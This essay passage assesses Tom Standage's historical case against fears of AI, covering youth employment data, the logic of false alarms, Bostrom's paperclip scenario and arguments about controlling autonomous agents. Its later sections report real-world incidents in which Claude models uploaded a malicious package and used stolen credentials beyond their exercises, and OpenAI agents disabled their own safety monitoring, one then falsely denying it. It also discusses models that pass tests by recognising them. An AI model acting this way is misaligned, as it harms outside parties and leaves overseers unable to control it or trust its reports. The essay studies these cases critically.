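This seems to me the right way to state the objection to Standage's argument, except that it needs one more step.

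The money that people save on cheap goods creates work elsewhere, so AI would cause lasting unemployment only if it could do the new tasks as well as the old ones. Horses couldn't switch to other work when machines replaced them, but people have always been able to move to something machines couldn't do. The objection is that a sufficiently general AI might be able to do the new work before people can move to it. In his lecture *A World Without Work*, Susskind thinks lasting technological unemployment is possible for a similar reason, even though past fears of it proved wrong.

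Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply that people want some things only from other people, such as hospitality, coaching and live sport. They add that machines couldn't yet do many tasks, from clearing a restaurant table to coming up with useful new ideas. They expected this second advantage to last at least a decade. That decade is now over, and the advantage looks much weaker for mental tasks than for physical ones.

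Their remaining replies are about income. Unlike horses, people can own capital, vote and revolt. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund ($1,884 each in 2014), and a state could do something similar with the profits from robots. This might well prevent poverty, but proposing it means giving up the claim that jobs will adjust. Such a dividend would also depend on politics, since the poorer half of the population owns almost no capital.

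Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, defends the claim about jobs more directly. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues that automation always leaves bottlenecks that need people. He makes an exception for mediocre AI, not superintelligence. The weaving arithmetic suggests one way mediocre AI could reduce employment. If a machine is just good enough to replace a worker but hardly any cheaper, it removes the job without lowering the price enough to create others.

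### What has happened to young workers

Wladawsky-Berger reports that Standage predicted concern about graduates' jobs would deepen in 2026. That prediction could come true whether or not AI was taking the jobs.

The most discussed evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed individual workers' monthly pay records through September 2025 and compared occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after controlling for shocks to each firm. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

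Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated the study in August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) puts the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Both figures use a simpler measure than the one behind the 16%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, which gives the 19% gap (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A bit more than half of the gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

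Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. The falls in employment were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks and in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. Experienced workers with tacit knowledge made gains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it was visible before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They also found no widespread displacement across the economy.

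Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after controlling for remote work. In *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal suggest that other factors probably drove the fall around 2022, but that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024, when the decline becomes notable in the version with added controls.

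Unemployment figures are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when they usually have the most trouble finding work. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

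SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young workers without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. Across all ages, unemployment has risen 0.77 points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed. A large Danish study that SIEPR cites found that AI had changed how workers spend their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

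The payroll and household results may both be right. When a graduate can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls without unemployment rising. Standage's argument predicts this adjustment, although the graduate may earn less for years. His remedies don't quite fit such graduates, since retraining and flexicurity mostly help workers who already had a job. If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers from AI, young people need a first job to acquire it.

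## Whether fears of new technology repeat, and whether AI breaks the pattern

People have feared other things from new machines besides unemployment. Standage has collected many of these fears, along with extravagant hopes that lead him to distrust optimistic predictions as much as dire ones.

Standage's best collection of doomsayers is *The Culture War*, a 2006 Wired article written when American politicians were worried about violent video games. It describes past attacks on novels, the waltz, films, the telephone, comic books and rock music. In 1790, for example, the clergyman Enos Hitchcock complained that novels had corrupted the morals of many promising young people. Standage later told a similar story about coffee houses, which the Oxford scholar Anthony Wood blamed in the 1670s for the decline of serious learning. But an argument about gravity in a London coffee house helped to prompt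 Isaac Newton's *Principia*.

*The Victorian Internet* describes how enthusiasts in 1858 predicted that the first Atlantic telegraph cable would end old hostilities between nations. The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later.

Distrusting both groups is sensible, but it isn't a way to predict what will happen. The truth need not lie halfway between them, and both can be partly right, because a technology can do a great deal of both good and harm.

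### The scribe who hated printing

Standage discusses printing mainly in *Writing on the Wall*, his book on the forerunners of social media, where he describes how printers in one German town after another reissued Martin Luther's pamphlets. The book isn't about AI, and he mentions printing only in passing, if at all, in his signed writing on AI. Anyone who applies his account of printing to AI therefore has to make most of the argument themselves.

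Filippo de Strata, a friar and scribe in Venice, makes a good test case. Four or five years after printing reached the city in 1469, he wrote a Latin poem asking the doge, Nicolò Marcello, to curb the printers. He wrote that the pen was a virgin and the printing press a whore. He complained that cheap books were starving honest scribes and that the printers' texts were full of mistakes. He also thought Ovid's love poetry would corrupt the young, and that ignorant people would read a little and consider themselves learned.

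He was right about his own trade. Within a few decades hardly anyone could make a living by copying books, although some scribes moved into correcting proofs or writing contracts and letters. Readers benefited from cheaper books. Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who edited texts for Rome's first printers, told the pope in 1468 that books cost about a fifth of what they used to.

De Strata was partly right about mistakes, since a printer's error spoiled hundreds of copies while a scribe's spoiled only one. In 1631 the king's printers in London produced a Bible that commanded its readers to commit adultery. But a printer could also correct an error in every copy of the next edition. Printing did bring Ovid's poems to far more young people, though few parents today would consider that a disaster.

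Printing's worst consequences don't appear in de Strata's poem. A manual for witch-hunters, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, had gone through more than a dozen printed editions by 1520. Luther's pamphlets helped to split the western church, and the wars of religion that followed killed millions. Printing was only one cause of those wars, but the upheaval was much larger than anything de Strata had in mind. A Venetian who dismissed him as a scribe protecting his income would have been right to reject his fears about Ovid, but very wrong to conclude that Europe faced no serious trouble.

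### What a record of false alarms can prove

The argument from past fears goes like this:

1. People feared many earlier technologies.
2. Most of those fears were false or exaggerated.
3. People fear AI.
4. **So:** the fear of AI is probably false or exaggerated.

This argument has some merit as a starting estimate. Someone who knows only that people are alarmed by a new invention shouldn't expect a catastrophe. But the second premise needs a count, and Standage's collection of silly-looking panics can't provide one.

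Such collections tend to leave out warnings that came true, because nobody calls those panics. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, and it damaged children's brains around the world. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, which limited the damage, but acting on a warning in this way can make it look exaggerated afterwards.

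A little probability shows how much the alarm itself is worth. Let *H* mean that a technology does serious harm and *F* that people fear it. Then

P(*H* | *F*) / P(not *H* | *F*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*F* | *H*) / P(*F* | not *H*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that one major technology in ten does serious harm, and that people raise the alarm about all the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. Hearing the alarm then raises the chance of harm from 10% to 11%. If people fear nearly everything, their fear is almost no evidence of danger. It's no evidence of safety either, because the chance of harm was already 10% before anyone complained. The estimate depends almost entirely on that initial 10%, which has to come from a record of what technologies did, not of what people said about them.

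Evidence about a specific mechanism can move the estimate much further. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. They worked out that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. This addressed the physical process that would decide the outcome, which an argument that people had always feared new explosives would not have done. Such calculations can still go wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

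Fears of extinction are also harder to judge from history. If each of *n* technologies had a probability *p* of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 35% for ten technologies at 10% each. But any historian looking back will find that humanity survived, whatever *p* was, because nobody would be left to record the other outcome. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called this effect the "anthropic shadow".

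Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should discount their own survival as evidence. Even if they should discount it completely, that gives no reason to think *p* is high. The objection also doesn't apply to disasters that leave witnesses. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has.

Most of the technologies in the historical record also could not have killed everyone, so surviving them is hardly evidence that we would survive one that might. The exceptions are nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered germs, which are too few to give a useful survival rate.

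### Bostrom in the 2016 report

In his 2016 special report for The Economist, Standage did examine a way AI could cause disaster. The chapter on existential risk, *Frankenstein’s paperclips*, begins with a thought experiment by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. An AI sets out to collect as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself to get more of them, resists every attempt to divert it, and finally turns the Earth into paperclip factories. A harmless-looking goal could still lead to disaster because resources, greater ability and freedom from interference would help with almost any goal. Bostrom adds that even an AI on an isolated computer might talk its keepers into letting it out.

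Bostrom concludes that advanced AI is not just another technology. He therefore rejects the comparison with earlier technologies that the rest of Standage's report relies on, so listing such technologies isn't enough to refute him.

The chapter traces the idea from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in 1818 to the first proposal, in 1965, that an AI might improve itself in an "intelligence explosion". But most of its reassurance comes from people who build AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, said that much of the alarm came from "people not working directly at the coal face". He thought the paperclip story unrealistic, but he agreed with Bostrom that it was right to ask what would motivate an AI, and DeepMind had just published a paper with Bostrom's institute on how to build off switches. Experts who met in 2009 had also considered safety a subject for research but not an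 immediate concern. These views are more cautious than the chapter's subtitle, according to which techies don't believe that AI will run out of control.

Expert opinion of this kind goes out of date. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many leading researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, partly because AI could then barely guide a robot to open a door. Even at the time, other experts disagreed. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, listed prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, including Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis. In 2023 Hassabis signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His 2016 view could still be the correct one, but he was the best expert source in Standage's chapter and no longer supports its argument.

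The Economist had already gone a bit further in an unsigned 2015 editorial, *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*. It allows that dread of our own creations "is hardly new", but adds that "just dismissing" such fears "as science fiction seems like self-deception". That seems about right, because a fear's age is a reason to examine it calmly but not a reason to ignore it.

### Looms, dynamos and agents

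The most serious reason for thinking that AI breaks the pattern is its autonomy, its capacity to choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most people who raise this objection are arguing against historical comparisons in general and don't name Standage. It can be put in four lines:

1. Looms and dynamos pursued no goals, so they did not work against people who tried to stop them.
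2. People kept past technologies under control largely for that reason.
3. AI agents choose steps towards goals, including steps that their makers neither foresaw nor wanted.
4. **So:** people's success in controlling past technologies is weak evidence that they will control AI.

The first premise is nearly true. Watt's steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that closed a valve when the engine ran too fast, so in a thin sense it aimed at a certain speed. But it could only adjust that valve. An engineer who shut off the steam didn't have to worry that the engine would look for another supply. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can try something else, even when the obstacle is a safety measure. It doesn't need to be conscious or to want anything in the human sense to do this, since a person may have given it the goal.

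The second premise is weaker. Leaded petrol had no goals, yet people failed to control it for decades because companies were making money from it. People have also managed things that do make choices. Horses bolted and threw their riders, but cities still relied on them. Being more intelligent than horses helped people manage them.

The 2015 editorial whose subtitle begins *Powerful computers will reshape humanity's future* compares AI to government bureaucracies, markets and armies, which have superhuman capacities and interests of their own, but which societies have learned to live with under laws and oversight. These are closer precedents than the loom, though less comforting than they first appear. Armies sometimes overthrow governments, even though they consist of people who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. An organisation made of AI agents might lack that check.

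The conclusion holds despite these doubts, but it only removes a reason for confidence. Showing that people will lose control of AI would require separate arguments that AI systems will pursue something people don't want, resist correction, and be capable enough to succeed.

### Keeping control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly because organisations adapt slowly, also think people can keep control of it with fairly ordinary methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do large-scale damage only if it also has access to money, machinery or other systems, and people decide how much access to give it.

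They propose methods engineers already use elsewhere: audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves oddly, and giving each program only the permissions it needs. They expect this supervision to become a large part of human work. Companies would have commercial reasons to supervise AI, since an AI that nobody can control isn't much use to them.

Their answer to the paperclip story follows from this. An AI will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that follows its instructions to absurd lengths would fail that test long before anyone let it run a factory.

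The Economist, in an unsigned article on their work in September 2025, was broadly sympathetic but considered them too dismissive of deception and of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intend. This objection is central to the argument because reliability in small matters is a good guide to reliability in large ones only if the system behaves the same way in both. A clumsy AI would probably fail the early tests, but one that could tell when it was being tested might pass them.

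Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

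Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that they had explained away good evidence that the surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release, which counts against the idea that a system's behaviour in trials will show whether it deserves more responsibility.

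Yet Anthropic believes that an ordinary precaution, cutting the exercises off from the internet as planned, would have prevented all four incidents, and its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. Cutting off internet access doesn't depend on what the model writes, but one of Anthropic's other monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

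Faulty isolation doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it access.

OpenAI's disclosures in October bear more directly on deception. By the middle of the month it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A few days later it described two more, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

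The third premise of the autonomy objection is therefore no longer speculative, because agents do choose harmful steps that their makers didn't want, sometimes over many hours of work. This behaviour is still very far from causing human extinction. In the four Claude incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently. But even the worst of these cases looks like a reckless attempt to finish a job, with no sign of a plan to take power. A catastrophe of Bostrom's kind would need far more capable systems, and goals that they kept pursuing against organised human resistance.

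### The letter for 2027

Standage's World Ahead letter for 2027 came out on 17 November 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's disclosures. Fayn's *The Economist'e göre 2027'ye damga vuracak 10 gelişme* (2026), a report on a Turkish news site, names him as the letter's author, so the views in it are probably his. In Russia, Коммерсантъ's *The Economist спрогнозировал главные события 2027 года* (2026) summarised the letter's theme as reality catching up with science fiction: drones have changed war, taxis drive themselves and AI models slip out of control. Карпенко's *Кризисы и перезапуск Голливуда* (2026), a report for Russian state television, added that upheaval from AI is practically inevitable according to the forecast. The forecast also includes a growing backlash against big technology companies as people worry more about AI's effects.

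Standage's view of AI risk has shifted. In 2016 he treated loss of control as a philosopher's thought experiment, which he could answer with the doubts of people in the industry. In his letter for 2024, he suggested that talk of existential risk might be a decoy. A year ago, in a press release carried by Webull, he asked whether AI would produce "a boom, a bust or a backlash". He now forecasts the backlash and says that loss of control already happens.

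This looks like a concession about what AI is like, but not yet a change in Standage's general outlook. Nothing in the coverage suggests he now expects extinction or has given up on historical comparison. His account of new technologies would also predict a growing backlash. He may well be right that people are resisting mainly out of fear of the future, but that doesn't tell us whether the fear is justified. If models already slip out of control, people have better reason to fear AI than Hitchcock had to fear novels.
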